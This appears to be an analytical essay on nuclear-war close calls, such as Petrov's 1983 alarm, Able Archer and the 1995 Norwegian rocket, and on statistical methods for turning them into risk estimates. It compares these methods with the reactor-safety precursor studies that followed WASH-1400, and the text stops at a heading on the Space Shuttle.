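The strongest reason for reassurance is that both faults were in computers that handled the warnings, while the satellites and radars worked normally. Officials had a separate way to check each alarm, and it worked quickly both times. Bennett thinks false alarms outside a crisis are unlikely to lead to nuclear use, but that they expose faults that could be much more dangerous during one.

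An incident from the Cuban missile crisis supports his caution. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. A test tape was running just as a satellite unexpectedly came into view. The facility that should have warned them about the satellite had been given other work because of the crisis, and the radars that could have checked the report were not operating. The operators discovered the error only after the expected impact time passed without an explosion.

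In a later declassified memo quoted by Baum and colleagues, a State Department official writes that alerts like the 1979 alarm are "not a rare occurrence" and complains of "complacency" in handling them. The memo is evidence of a recurring fault, but it doesn't suggest that the president was close to ordering a launch.

### Petrov and Able Archer

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. The satellite had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

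Those who find the incident alarming stress how much depended on one man's judgement. A more obedient officer might have reported an attack, and his superiors would have had less time to consider the same faulty data. But such a report would have been only an early step towards a launch. Other officers and the country's leaders would still have had to act on it, and ground radars could have contradicted it. Sunlight could not have caused the same error on radar, so the radars were an independent check, though a late one, because they cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. The leaders would also have had to believe that the United States had begun a nuclear war with very few missiles.

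There is little evidence about what Petrov's superiors would have done, which is the point that matters most. Bennett notes that the known Soviet incidents are known from American intelligence and participants' memoirs, because Moscow has declassified so little. Petrov's alarm is not on Bennett's list of well-documented close calls. Bennett counts a false alarm only if the warning reached senior leaders or raised the alert level of nuclear forces, and Petrov prevented both.

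Six weeks later, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in western Europe that simulated a nuclear attack. Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike, and their intelligence services watched for signs that the exercise was cover for a real attack. The Soviet Union moved leaders to a bunker and put nuclear bombers on runway alert.

This differs from a false alarm because no sensor had reported a missile, so there was no report for other sensors to rule out. If Soviet leaders thought an attack was coming, they might have decided to strike first. But a state that fears a surprise attack may put its bombers on alert simply so that they survive it, and there is no known Soviet order to attack.

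Documents released later have made the Soviet fear look more serious. In 2015 the US government declassified a 1990 review by a presidential advisory board, which concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The board also credited American officers in Europe who saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond with one of their own. American records published in 2021 describe Soviet air units preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Because all these documents are American, they cannot establish what Soviet leaders intended.

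Able Archer also makes Petrov's alarm more worrying. If the satellite had given its false alarm during the exercise, Soviet officers would have had two apparent signs of attack at once.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket off the northern coast of Norway. Its flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile intended to explode high above Russia and blind the country's radars before a larger attack. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the case used to authorise a launch. When satellites detected no further missiles, Russian officials declared a false alarm. The rocket carried scientific instruments. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar operators.

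Of the false alarms described here, this one went furthest up the chain of command. The fact that there was only one missile was also less reassuring than usual, because an attack meant to blind the radars would begin with a single missile. But Yeltsin was not in a crisis with the United States, and even if a missile had damaged the radars, he could still have used satellites to check for the attack that was supposed to follow.

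Activating the case made a launch possible, but it doesn't show that Yeltsin was inclined to order one. Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched when they explain their model, but in the same paper's dataset they write that its forces prepared to retaliate if the rocket proved to be the start of a larger attack. The second description fits the known facts better. Minutes of what Yeltsin's advisers told him would be much better evidence than his public statement.

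### Sixty incidents without a score

The dataset compiled by Baum and colleagues runs from the bombing of Japan in 1945 to a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018.

| Kind of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| War or crisis in which leaders might have chosen to use nuclear weapons | 29 |
| Escalation that leaders did not intend | 5 |
| Unauthorised use, a non-state group's weapon or an accident | 11 |
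| False alarm | 15 |

The dataset's entries vary too much to count equally. They include the Cuban missile crisis, but also Aum Shinrikyo's purchase of an Australian ranch, where the Japanese cult hoped to mine uranium, and the Islamic State's search for "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist.

Baum and colleagues describe closeness as the gap between a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons and the threshold at which it would use them. An alarm or a military defeat raises the inclination. The threshold depends on who is in charge and how strongly they feel bound by the norm against nuclear use. The same alarm can therefore bring a state closer to using nuclear weapons under one leader than under another. Historians cannot observe either quantity, and for B-59 they would have to choose between conflicting accounts before estimating them. Baum and colleagues left scoring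 the close calls to later researchers.

The number of incidents also depends partly on how analysts count them. Baum and colleagues have one entry for the Cuban missile crisis as a whole and separate entries for four incidents within it. Bennett counts the crisis as one context for accidental or unauthorised use, and cites research that found twelve incidents within it. These twelve occurred under the same political tension and with the same forces on alert, so analysts should not treat them as independent tests of nuclear safety.

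### Luck or good judgement?

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the British research institute Chatham House, examine 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. They conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that none came close. He credits the people in charge, who he says were careful and responsible, with rare exceptions. The historian Francis Gavin is also sceptical, except about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since then.

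Both sides agree that people made careful decisions, but Lewis and colleagues call it luck that the right person was on duty, while Tertrais regards careful people as part of how the system works. They would disagree less if they knew how often someone else in the same post would have done the same.

Lewis and colleagues' result depends partly on the cases they chose. They left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they wanted to study how human judgement prevented nuclear use, and they thought misperception had not driven that crisis. Choosing incidents for the part that judgement played will make judgement look decisive. Tertrais uses a broader set of 49 cases. The absence of nuclear use in all of them is evidence that the average incident was not very dangerous, but one or two could still have been.

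Some kinds of evidence could help decide between them. Soviet duty logs might show whether other officers routinely dismissed false satellite warnings, as Petrov did, or usually reported them as attacks, which would make his decision a lucky exception. Launch instructions would show whether people such as Petrov or Savitsky faced further checks. Minutes written during the incidents would show what leaders believed before they knew the outcome. A complete list of alarms over some period, including the routine ones, would show how often a warning got past each check. The American conference records for 1977 to 1983 come closest to this, but they cover only one country and no major nuclear crisis.

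Even complete archives would leave some questions open. Bennett notes that Arkhipov was reportedly the only one of three senior officers who argued against firing the torpedo. He asks whether the odds of a launch were therefore one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments. Historians also cannot know how the United States would have responded to a nuclear torpedo. They can use standing orders and contingency plans to narrow the possibilities, but not to determine what a frightened person would have done.

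Bennett therefore does not expect case studies to produce precise probabilities, but he thinks they are good at tracing how an accident or misunderstanding could lead to nuclear use, and at finding dangers leaders did not know about at the time. He also recommends studying situations in which leaders had similar reasons to consider nuclear weapons and apparently did not, such as Britain's war over the Falklands in 1982. Without such comparisons, historians may mistake something common to all crises for the cause of the dangerous ones.

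### Missing incidents and growing stories

Of the 15 false alarms in the dataset, ten were American, four were Soviet or Russian and one was French. None came from Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. American openness explains part of the gap, but the United States has also had nuclear weapons longest and once kept a very large force on alert. In an article also called *Too Close for Comfort*, Aghlani adds that governments want to protect their launch procedures and avoid embarrassment, and expects that some incidents remain unknown to outsiders.

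Most of the evidence on India and Pakistan concerns crises, and it can conflict. Lewis and colleagues, whom the dataset cites, report that Pakistan moved its nuclear weapons out of storage during the Kargil War of 1999. Pervez Musharraf, then head of the army, later wrote that Pakistan's delivery system was not even in operation. An analyst judging how close that war came to nuclear use has to decide which account to believe.

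Because of such gaps, Bennett treats the number of known incidents as a lower bound. But the incidents may look closer to nuclear war than they were, because witnesses and journalists can exaggerate. In 1952 President Truman claimed he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum involving a nuclear threat. Later research found no evidence of any ultimatum. Reports that a Soviet submarine carried nuclear weapons into the Bay of Bengal in 1971 seem to come from confusion over the term "nuclear submarine", which refers to the engine.

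The story of B-59 has changed as people repeated it. The Maritime Executive attributes the captain's outburst about sinking the Americans to a political officer named Valentin Grigorievich, but those were the first name and patronymic of the captain himself, Savitsky. A reader who took this as a separate account would think that a second officer had wanted to fire.

The remedy is to trace each story to its earliest source and count witnesses instead of articles. This can make a famous incident seem less alarming, but it cannot uncover one that a government has kept secret. Bennett expects future dangers to come less from a repeat of the American-Soviet standoff than from newer nuclear states with small, dispersed arsenals, powerful military officers and limited warning systems. Past incidents in those states are also the least known.

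## Turning close calls into a probability

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which tails means no nuclear war. The coin has landed on tails every year since 1955, but he thinks it sometimes teetered on its edge first. He thinks these close calls help to settle a disagreement between two former US defence secretaries. James Schlesinger expected the US to depend on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara thought that this would destroy nations. If every toss had landed straight on tails, the coin would look heavily weighted and Schlesinger would probably be right, but the close calls are evidence for McNamara's view.

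To estimate the probability of nuclear war from close calls, an analyst has to know how often close calls happen and how often they lead to war. She can estimate the first by counting close calls. The second is harder to estimate because no close call has yet ended in nuclear war.

### Why the number of incidents cancels out

The simplest method is to multiply the yearly chance of a close call by the chance that a close call becomes a nuclear war. An estimate posted on an online forum in 2022 does this by applying Laplace's rule twice to 16 close calls since 1953. Sixteen close calls in 69 years give a 17/71, or 24 percent, chance of another in the next year. None of the 16 became a nuclear war, so the rule gives a 1/18, or 5.6 percent, chance that the next one will (the post gives 5.8 percent). Multiplying 24 percent by the post's 5.8 percent gives a 1.4 percent chance of nuclear war a year.

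But 69 years without nuclear war would have given 1/71 on their own, which is also 1.4 percent. The agreement is no accident. For *N* close calls in *T* years, the product is

(N + 1)/((T + 2)(N + 2))

This equals 1/(T + 2) multiplied by (N + 1)/(N + 2). The first factor is the estimate based on years alone, and the second is close to 1 unless there have been very few close calls. The table uses T = 81, the number of years since 1945.

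| Close calls in 81 years | Chance of one next year | Chance that it becomes nuclear war | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.8% | 20% | 0.96% |
| 16 | 20% | 5.6% | 1.14% |
| 60 | 73% | 1.6% | 1.19% |
| Not counted | | | 1.20% |

Each additional close call raises the estimated frequency of close calls, but because it ended without war, it also lowers the estimated chance that a close call leads to war, by almost the same proportion. If historians opened the Russian archives and found 44 new incidents to add to the 16, an analyst using this method would barely change her estimate of the overall risk. Similarly, in Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model, the number of alarms hardly affected the estimated risk in calm periods.

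If close calls became a tenth as frequent, the risk would also fall to about a tenth, because the chance of escalation is estimated from past incidents and would stay the same. The forum author thought an estimate a tenth as high might be reasonable today, since warning systems have improved and officers now know about earlier false alarms. But governments release their records slowly, so recent decades would show fewer known incidents even if the true rate had not changed.

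### Evidence about escalation

The cancellation depends on learning about escalation only from the close calls themselves. If the analyst also has outside evidence equivalent to watching 1,000 close calls, one of which led to nuclear war, the same arithmetic gives a risk of 0.04 percent a year for 16 close calls in 81 years, and 0.14 percent for 60. The count now affects the result because a few dozen harmless incidents barely change an estimate of escalation based on a thousand.

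Nobody has observed 1,000 nuclear close calls, so Hellman suggests looking at occasions when non-nuclear deterrence failed, such as the start of the First World War, and at war games that ended badly. In 2018 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, described a game that ended in global nuclear war. Such games can show how a conflict might escalate, but they are poor evidence of how often one would, because the players know that nobody will die and governments keep most of the results secret.

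Hellman also estimates how close an incident came to disaster from the views of the people involved. He thinks around 25 percent is a reasonable probability for B-59 using its nuclear torpedo, since by his account one of two officers wanted to fire it. In 1999 a British general at Pristina airport in Kosovo refused an American superior's order because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops. Hellman puts the chance that the British general would have agreed with the order at roughly 50 percent, because one of the two generals did think the risk worth taking. But that general had given the order, so his opinion is weak evidence of what another officer in the British general's place would have done.

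*Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) relies even more heavily on judgement. It uses only two incidents, the Cuban missile crisis and Petrov's alarm. They were 21 years apart, and another 36 years passed without a third, so Graves estimated one such incident every 57 years. He put the chance that a repeat of either would lead to nuclear war at 30 to 60 percent, with an average of 44. Graves reports an 11 percent chance of nuclear war in 40 years, but these inputs give about 27 percent. If each incident had a 44 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the world had a 31 percent chance of avoiding it both times, so the fact that it did is only weak evidence against his judgement.

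### Lundgren's estimate for the Cold War

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, combines judgements like these with the evidence that no nuclear war occurred to estimate the chance that the Cold War would have led to one. Because the outcome is already known, his estimate is best read as how often such a period would end in nuclear war if history could be run many times.

For crises, Lundgren starts with Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates of the risk during the Cuban missile crisis. The midpoint of Kennedy's range is 41.7 percent and Bundy's figure is 1 percent, which average to 21.3 percent. Lundgren assumes that nuclear war would have needed a trigger, such as an American attack on Cuba, and that a trigger would have led to nuclear war half the time. His prior for the trigger is therefore 42.7 percent. Some evidence suggests that an attack was a serious possibility. According to Hellman,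 Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes, and a second version of Kennedy's televised speech announced that the bombing had already happened.

Because the United States did not attack, Lundgren lowers the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis from 21.3 to 11.5 percent. The drop is large because he gives his prior only about as much weight as one past crisis. He then assumes that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as the Cuban one. They also passed without a trigger, and he ends with a 14.3 percent chance of nuclear war from all crises combined.

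This figure depends mainly on whose opinion goes into the prior. The same calculation gives about 2 percent for the whole Cold War using Bundy's estimate of 1 percent, and about 43 percent using Kennedy's 41.7 percent.

The second part of the model covers mishaps, meaning accidents and false alarms that someone might mistake for enemy action. Lundgren starts from a list of twenty compiled by Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, and allows for a similar number on the Soviet side. He weights each mishap by how easily it could be mistaken for an attack. A mishap during a crisis counts as one unit, and a mishap outside a crisis counts as half a unit. A false warning of a missile attack counts as five units, because leaders would have fifteen minutes or less to find the error.

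| Kind of mishap | Units of risk | Chance of nuclear war if someone mistakes it for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mishaps during crises | 40 | 30% |
| 40 mishaps outside crises | 20 | 10% |
| 6 missile-warning incidents, with Able Archer counted as three | 40 | 13 to 76% |

His prior gives each unit a 10 percent chance of being mistaken for an attack. He counts one mistake in the 100 units, which lowers the chance to 1.4 percent per unit. Leaving out the Norwegian rocket, which came after the Cold War, he gets a 34.9 percent chance of nuclear war from mishaps, with a 95 percent range of 3.5 to 78.3 percent. For crises and mishaps together, he gets a 44.3 percent chance over 44 years, or 1.3 percent a year.

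Here too, the number of mishaps has little effect on the estimate. Doubling every kind of mishap while keeping the single mistake would change the 34.9 percent by less than a percentage point. Lundgren considers Able Archer one of the incidents most likely to lead to war if misread, and it accounts for 15 of the 100 units. When he removed it, the estimate fell only to 33.2 percent, because this took out both a source of danger and a piece of evidence that people usually avoid mistakes.

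Removing Petrov's alarm, however, cuts the estimate to 14.6 percent, because it is the only incident counted as a mistake. Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, but Lundgren counts it as a mistake by the Soviet command, which had built an unreliable system and expected its officers to pass on such warnings. If the alarm stays in the model but counts as an error that the system caught, the estimate is again about 14 percent. If a second incident also counted as a mistake, the estimate would be about 51 percent.

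This sensitivity does not show that Petrov's alarm was the most dangerous moment of the Cold War. Lundgren estimates a 40 percent chance of war if Petrov had not declared the alarm false, and an 80 percent chance if Soviet leaders had mistaken Able Archer for an attack. The figures in the table are lower because they allow for alarms that never reach the highest authority. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks even a confirmed alarm would not have led to a launch. He says that at least three higher command centres would have assessed it, and that Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing.

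Accepting Podvig's view would hardly change the result. If Petrov's alarm could not have caused a war but still counted as a mistake, the model would give about 34 percent, because the mistake raises the estimated error rate for all the other mishaps. An error in a Soviet satellite system therefore raises the estimated danger of an American bomber crash. This is the weakest part of the model, since there is little reason to expect Soviet satellites and American bombers to have similar error rates.

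Lundgren also halved and doubled the seven main inputs. The estimated chance of nuclear war over the Cold War was 7.3 percent (about 0.2 percent a year) with all seven at their optimistic values and 91.2 percent (about 5.5 percent a year) with all at their pessimistic values. These extremes are less plausible than the middle of the range because the seven inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but some of these guesses could easily be off by more than a factor of two.

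Lundgren estimates a third pathway, in which a conventional world war becomes nuclear, without using close calls. He starts with the rate of such wars between 1855 and 1945, about 2.5 percent for each year that began in peace, and uses the evidence since 1945 to estimate how much nuclear weapons have reduced it. If 65 percent of these wars would become nuclear, the pathway adds a 19.2 percent chance of nuclear war. Including this pathway, and allowing for crises and mishaps that might have happened but did not, raises his estimate for the Cold War to 60.9 percent, or 2.1 percent a year.

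### Real danger or working safeguards

Every close call raises the choice Lundgren faced over Petrov. The serious failure suggests that the system is dangerous, but the fact that something stopped it suggests that the system is safe. An analyst can weigh the two by estimating how likely both events would be if the system were dangerous and how likely they would be if it were safe.

Suppose a country's warning system is either leaky or sound. In a leaky system, there is a 50 percent chance over some period that a false alarm reaches the last check. If one does, there is a 50 percent chance that the check fails and war follows. In a sound system, these chances are 10 and 5 percent. An analyst who considers both equally likely then learns that a false alarm reached the last check and that the check held.

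| Evidence | If the system is leaky | If the system is sound | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm reaches the last check | 50% | 10% | Leaky, by 5 to 1 |
| The last check holds | 50% | 95% | Sound, by 1.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 25% | 9.5% | Leaky, by 2.6 to 1 |

When she knew only that there had been no war, she would have put the chance of war over another such period at 11 percent. After learning about the alarm, she should raise it to 18 percent because, although the check worked, a sound system would probably never have needed it.

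Now suppose the quality of the system does not affect the cause of the alarm, so the alarm had a 50 percent chance of reaching the last check in either system. She then learns nothing from the alarm about which system she has, but the check holding is evidence that she has the sound one. Her estimate of the chance of war therefore falls from 12 to 10 percent.

The same close call can therefore be bad news or good news. The training tape of 1979 is closer to bad news, because a well-run organisation would keep test data out of its live warning system. The sunlight that set off Petrov's alarm is closer to good news, though better designers might have foreseen it. In both versions, the probabilities come from the analyst's beliefs about how warning systems work, not from the incident alone.

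Simon Beard, writing for CRASSH, a research centre in Cambridge, accepts both readings. He regards close calls as a regular product of having nuclear weapons rather than freak accidents, but thinks few of them escalate much further because "cool heads tend to prevail". He estimates the probability of nuclear war at around 0.1 percent a year, possibly considerably higher, by comparing four published estimates, including Lundgren's. His figure is therefore not independent evidence of how reliably people stop close calls from escalating.

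### Borrowing a ratio from other fields

Alexei Turchin, a writer on extinction risks, takes the missing escalation rate from industries that have had both close calls and accidents. One of his sources gives 50 to 100 close calls for every accident, while others give 300, 600 or, for unplanned maintenance, 3,000. Turchin uses 100. He estimates the world has about one close call a year from all causes, including epidemics, and concludes that a global catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

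The table applies some of these ratios to nuclear war, using the forum's 16 incidents in 69 years and the 60 that Baum and colleagues collected for the 73 years to 2018.

| Close calls per war | Annual risk from 16 incidents | Annual risk from 60 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.46% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.23% | 0.82% |
| 600 | 0.04% | 0.14% |
| 3,000 | 0.008% | 0.03% |

The number of close calls matters here because the ratio of wars to close calls comes from outside the record. But the largest figure is more than 200 times the smallest, and the absence of nuclear war does little to narrow the range. If one close call in 100 led to war, there would be a 55 percent chance of getting through 60 close calls without one. At one in 3,000, the chance would be 98 percent. The record makes only ratios of about one in 20 or higher look unlikely.

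Turchin assumed 100 close calls per catastrophe because the kinds of danger with the lowest ratios will cause most of the catastrophes. This is true, but it doesn't show that nuclear war is one of those dangers. If the right ratio for nuclear war is equally likely to be 100 or 3,000, the average chance of catastrophe per close call is 1 in 194, about half the 1 in 100 he assumes.

He also suspects that only about one nuclear close call in ten is publicly known. If so, the 60 known incidents imply 600 in total, and if each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a war, the chance of having had no war would be 0.2 percent. Turchin has suggested that we may live in an improbable world where the war happened not to occur. It is more reasonable to conclude that there have been fewer close calls or that they are less dangerous, since either would make the absence of war unsurprising.

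A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a close call. American operators held 999 Missile Display Conferences between 1977 and 1983. If each were a close call and one in 100 led to war, there would have been about ten nuclear wars in seven years. If only the six Threat Assessment Conferences count, the same ratio gives one war in about 117 years. A factory and a missile command may also define close calls very differently. Firms that encourage workers to report small slips will record many close calls per accident, while armed forces have reasons to keep theirs secret.

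### Podvig, Baum and the case against numbers

In October 2022, as Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian cities and power stations, commentators put the probability of nuclear war at between 10 and 25 percent, with one estimate of 16.8 percent. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* describes a dispute about whether such figures mean anything. Podvig argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, so turning a frequency into a probability is meaningless. Seth Baum replied that this objection applies only to probabilities based on frequencies. Bayesian estimates start from a prior, which can be subjective, and Baum thinks they help people consider many different scenarios.

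Podvig's objection is strong against estimates that only count incidents. Because of the cancellation, such estimates depend on little more than a prior and the number of years without nuclear war. Baum is right that the details of an incident can still change a reasonable person's mind, but how much they do depends on how close that person judges the incident came to war. Baum and colleagues declined to make that judgement for the 60 incidents they considered.

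Beres makes a more sweeping version of Podvig's objection in *The difficulty of predicting a nuclear war*. He claims that in logic and mathematics, probabilities must be based on how often relevant events have happened. The mathematics of probability doesn't require this, since its rules apply equally well to degrees of belief. Beres also judges how likely nuclear war is when he calls it "plausible".

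The Brookings article rejects frequency-based estimates and also doubts that Bayesian estimates can inform policy, because there is no way to decide between people whose subjective probabilities differ. Nobody has experience of nuclear war to draw on either, and the article quotes Alain Enthoven, an economist at RAND, telling an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." It recommends making comparisons such as "more than yesterday" and working to make each pathway to nuclear war less likely.

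Such comparisons do not help anyone choose between dangers, and neither does Vinton Cerf's refusal to rely on numbers. But Cerf still calls the risk unacceptable, so Graves went too far in telling a critic who refused to speculate about probabilities that this amounts in practice to treating the risk as negligible.

Subjective estimates really do disagree, though. In a study by Open Nuclear Network (2024), experts gave a median probability of 5 percent for a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, or about 0.24 percent a year. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other forecasting questions, gave 1 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. Both are far below Lundgren's figure for the Cold War. A single outcome can rarely settle who was right. In March 2022 Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster and one of Baum's co-authors, gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear use would kill at least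 one person by July. Nobody died, which both he and someone who gave 0.1 percent would have expected.

Brookings also identifies a bias in estimates made during a crisis. Leaders make threats in public and often work in private to reduce the danger, so outsiders see more of what raises the risk than of what lowers it. If outsiders raise their estimates each time a leader repeats a threat, the estimates will climb even though nothing has changed.

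The war in Ukraine shows how misleading a count of threats can be. Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Laplace's rule would give each a 1 in 137 chance of ending in nuclear use. At 48 threats a year, that is about a 35 percent chance per year, a figure that mostly reflects a record less than three years long. Carnegie Endowment's *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) finds that most of the 135 were alarming remarks or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russian nuclear forces. But in at least one serious episode, in late September and early October 2022, public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian advances.

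The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 presents the opposite problem. President Trump said that the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict. Pakistani and Indian analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or believed that the other had. If they are right, the war's peaceful end is weak evidence about what would happen if a government seriously considered using its nuclear weapons during a war.

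## Checking both methods where the accidents happened

Nobody can yet tell how accurate the estimates in the previous section are, because another few decades without nuclear war would be consistent with nearly all of them. Engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle and Concorde. Each built up a record without the accident people feared, along with evidence of faults that could lead to one, before an accident happened. Choosing cases that ended in accidents tends to make optimistic estimates look bad, but these cases still show how large the errors were and where they came from.

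### The reactor study of 1975

The worst reactor accidents involve core damage, in which the fuel overheats and melts. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it can melt if the cooling systems fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to calculate how often this would happen. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years tracing the combinations of failures that could melt a core and adding up their probabilities. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

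American reactors of the types the study covered had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. From that record alone, Laplace's rule would have given a melt probability of 1 in 202 per reactor-year, about 100 times the study's figure of 1 in 20,000. The record was consistent with the study's figure, at which 200 reactor-years without a melt were 99 percent likely. But they were also 82 percent likely at 1 in 1,000, so nearly all the support for the low figure came from the model.

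In 1978, a review committee criticised the study and recommended applying its methods to close calls, which reactor engineers call precursors. The Commission then announced that it did not regard the study's numerical estimates of overall risk as reliable (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal water supply, a relief valve stuck open, and part of the core melted.

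### What the close calls implied

The Commission set up a precursor programme that summer. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published its first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 event reports from American plants for 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. For each precursor, they estimated how likely core damage had been, given what had already gone wrong.

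Suppose a pump is out of order for a month, an emergency that requires it happens once every two years, and the backup fails once in 100 attempts. The chance of core damage from this fault is 1/24 times 1/100, or 1 in 2,400. If the emergency has already happened, the chance of core damage is just the chance that the remaining safety systems fail. Adding these chances over all the precursors gives an expected number of accidents, and dividing that number by the reactor-years gives the accident rate per reactor-year.

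The estimate was between 1.7 and 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) gives the figure as 2.3, or one in about 430 reactor-years, which is 46 times the WASH-1400 rate. But Three Mile Island accounted for about half of that figure, so the estimate was not based purely on close calls. A fire among the control cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California also contributed heavily. Without Three Mile Island, the estimate would still have been more than 20 times the WASH-1400 rate.

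William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, wrote that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. He doubted that anyone could say whether, in early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected every four years or every hundred.

Many of the individual failure rates agreed with those in WASH-1400 to within a factor of ten, but errors of that size compound along a chain of failures.

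For 1980 and 1981, the programme used the same selection criteria and found 58 precursors, but most were less serious. The estimated rate fell to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems and extra protection after Three Mile Island.

The later record fits the lower rate much better. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, count 3,440 American reactor-years since 1980, with no further core-damage accident. At 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, there should have been about eight, and the chance of none was 1 in 2,700. At the lower 1980 to 1981 rate, the chance of none was 58 percent. Either American reactors became much safer or the first estimate was too high, and probably both are true. Wheatley and colleagues see a hundredfold improvement in the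 precursor data, but Sattison warns that the programme later changed its methods too often for its reports to show an overall trend.

### Counting the accidents

The worldwide rate depends on which accidents an analyst counts. Raju counts eight accidents by the end of 2012 in which a significant amount of fuel melted in a commercial reactor: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one at Greifswald in East Germany, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011. In one of the Saint-Laurent accidents, about 50 kilograms of fuel melted. A book chapter, *General Conclusions*, counts 11 core meltdowns. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, covers a longer record but counts only three significant accidents, treating Fukushima as one.

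| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core meltdowns, *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Significant melting at commercial reactors, Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Three significant accidents, World Nuclear Association | 3 | over 20,000 | over 6,700 |

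Raju counts Fukushima three times because the total operating years include all three reactors. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are only one piece of evidence about how often such disasters happen. The estimated accident rate also depends on the period chosen. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* points out that most core melts happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental reactors.

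All these rates are 3 to 15 times the WASH-1400 rate. If 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of eight or more accidents in 15,247 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 700,000. The chance of three or more would have been 4 percent, which could be bad luck. The comparison is a little unfair, since WASH-1400 covered only American water-cooled designs and Chernobyl was a very different kind of reactor. The United States has had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 4,300 reactor-years. At the WASH-1400 rate, the chance of at least one was 19 percent, so that accident alone doesn't refute the study.

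Compared with a rate of one accident in 3,000 reactor-years, WASH-1400's estimate was too low by a factor of about seven, and the first precursor estimate was too high by a similar factor. Real improvements in safety may explain some of the overestimate, because the precursor estimate described American plants in the 1970s.

Raju uses the accident record to dispute more recent industry claims, including a core-damage rate of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year for a Russian design in India. Even counting Fukushima as one accident, he puts the chance that the true rate is that low at 4 in 10²⁴. The calculation tests whether past reactors were that safe on average, but the claim is about a new design. Raju replies that his conclusion holds even if safety has improved exponentially.

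He also gives an example of how such low figures arise. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

Precursors do not always give warning of such an event either. Wheatley and colleagues estimate rates for several regions, with and without the major accidents. In Eastern Europe, the precursors other than Chernobyl imply one core-damage accident in about 2,100 reactor-years, close to the rate implied by Chernobyl alone. In Japan, South Korea and India, the rate is about one in 7,100 without the events of the 2011 tsunami and about one in 740 with them. These figures are rough, and nobody could have used them as forecasts at the time because they include precursors from after the accidents.

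The tsunami also caused a close call at Fukushima Daini, a second plant nearby. One of its four outside power lines survived, and the operators prevented core damage.

How much a single disaster changes a forecast also depends on the model. Adding Fukushima's three meltdowns to the other five that Raju counts raises the average rate by about 60 percent. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* rejects the assumption that accidents are independent and uses a model that gives more weight to recent events. In that model, Fukushima increased the risk of a meltdown in the following year tenfold.

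### The Space Shuttle

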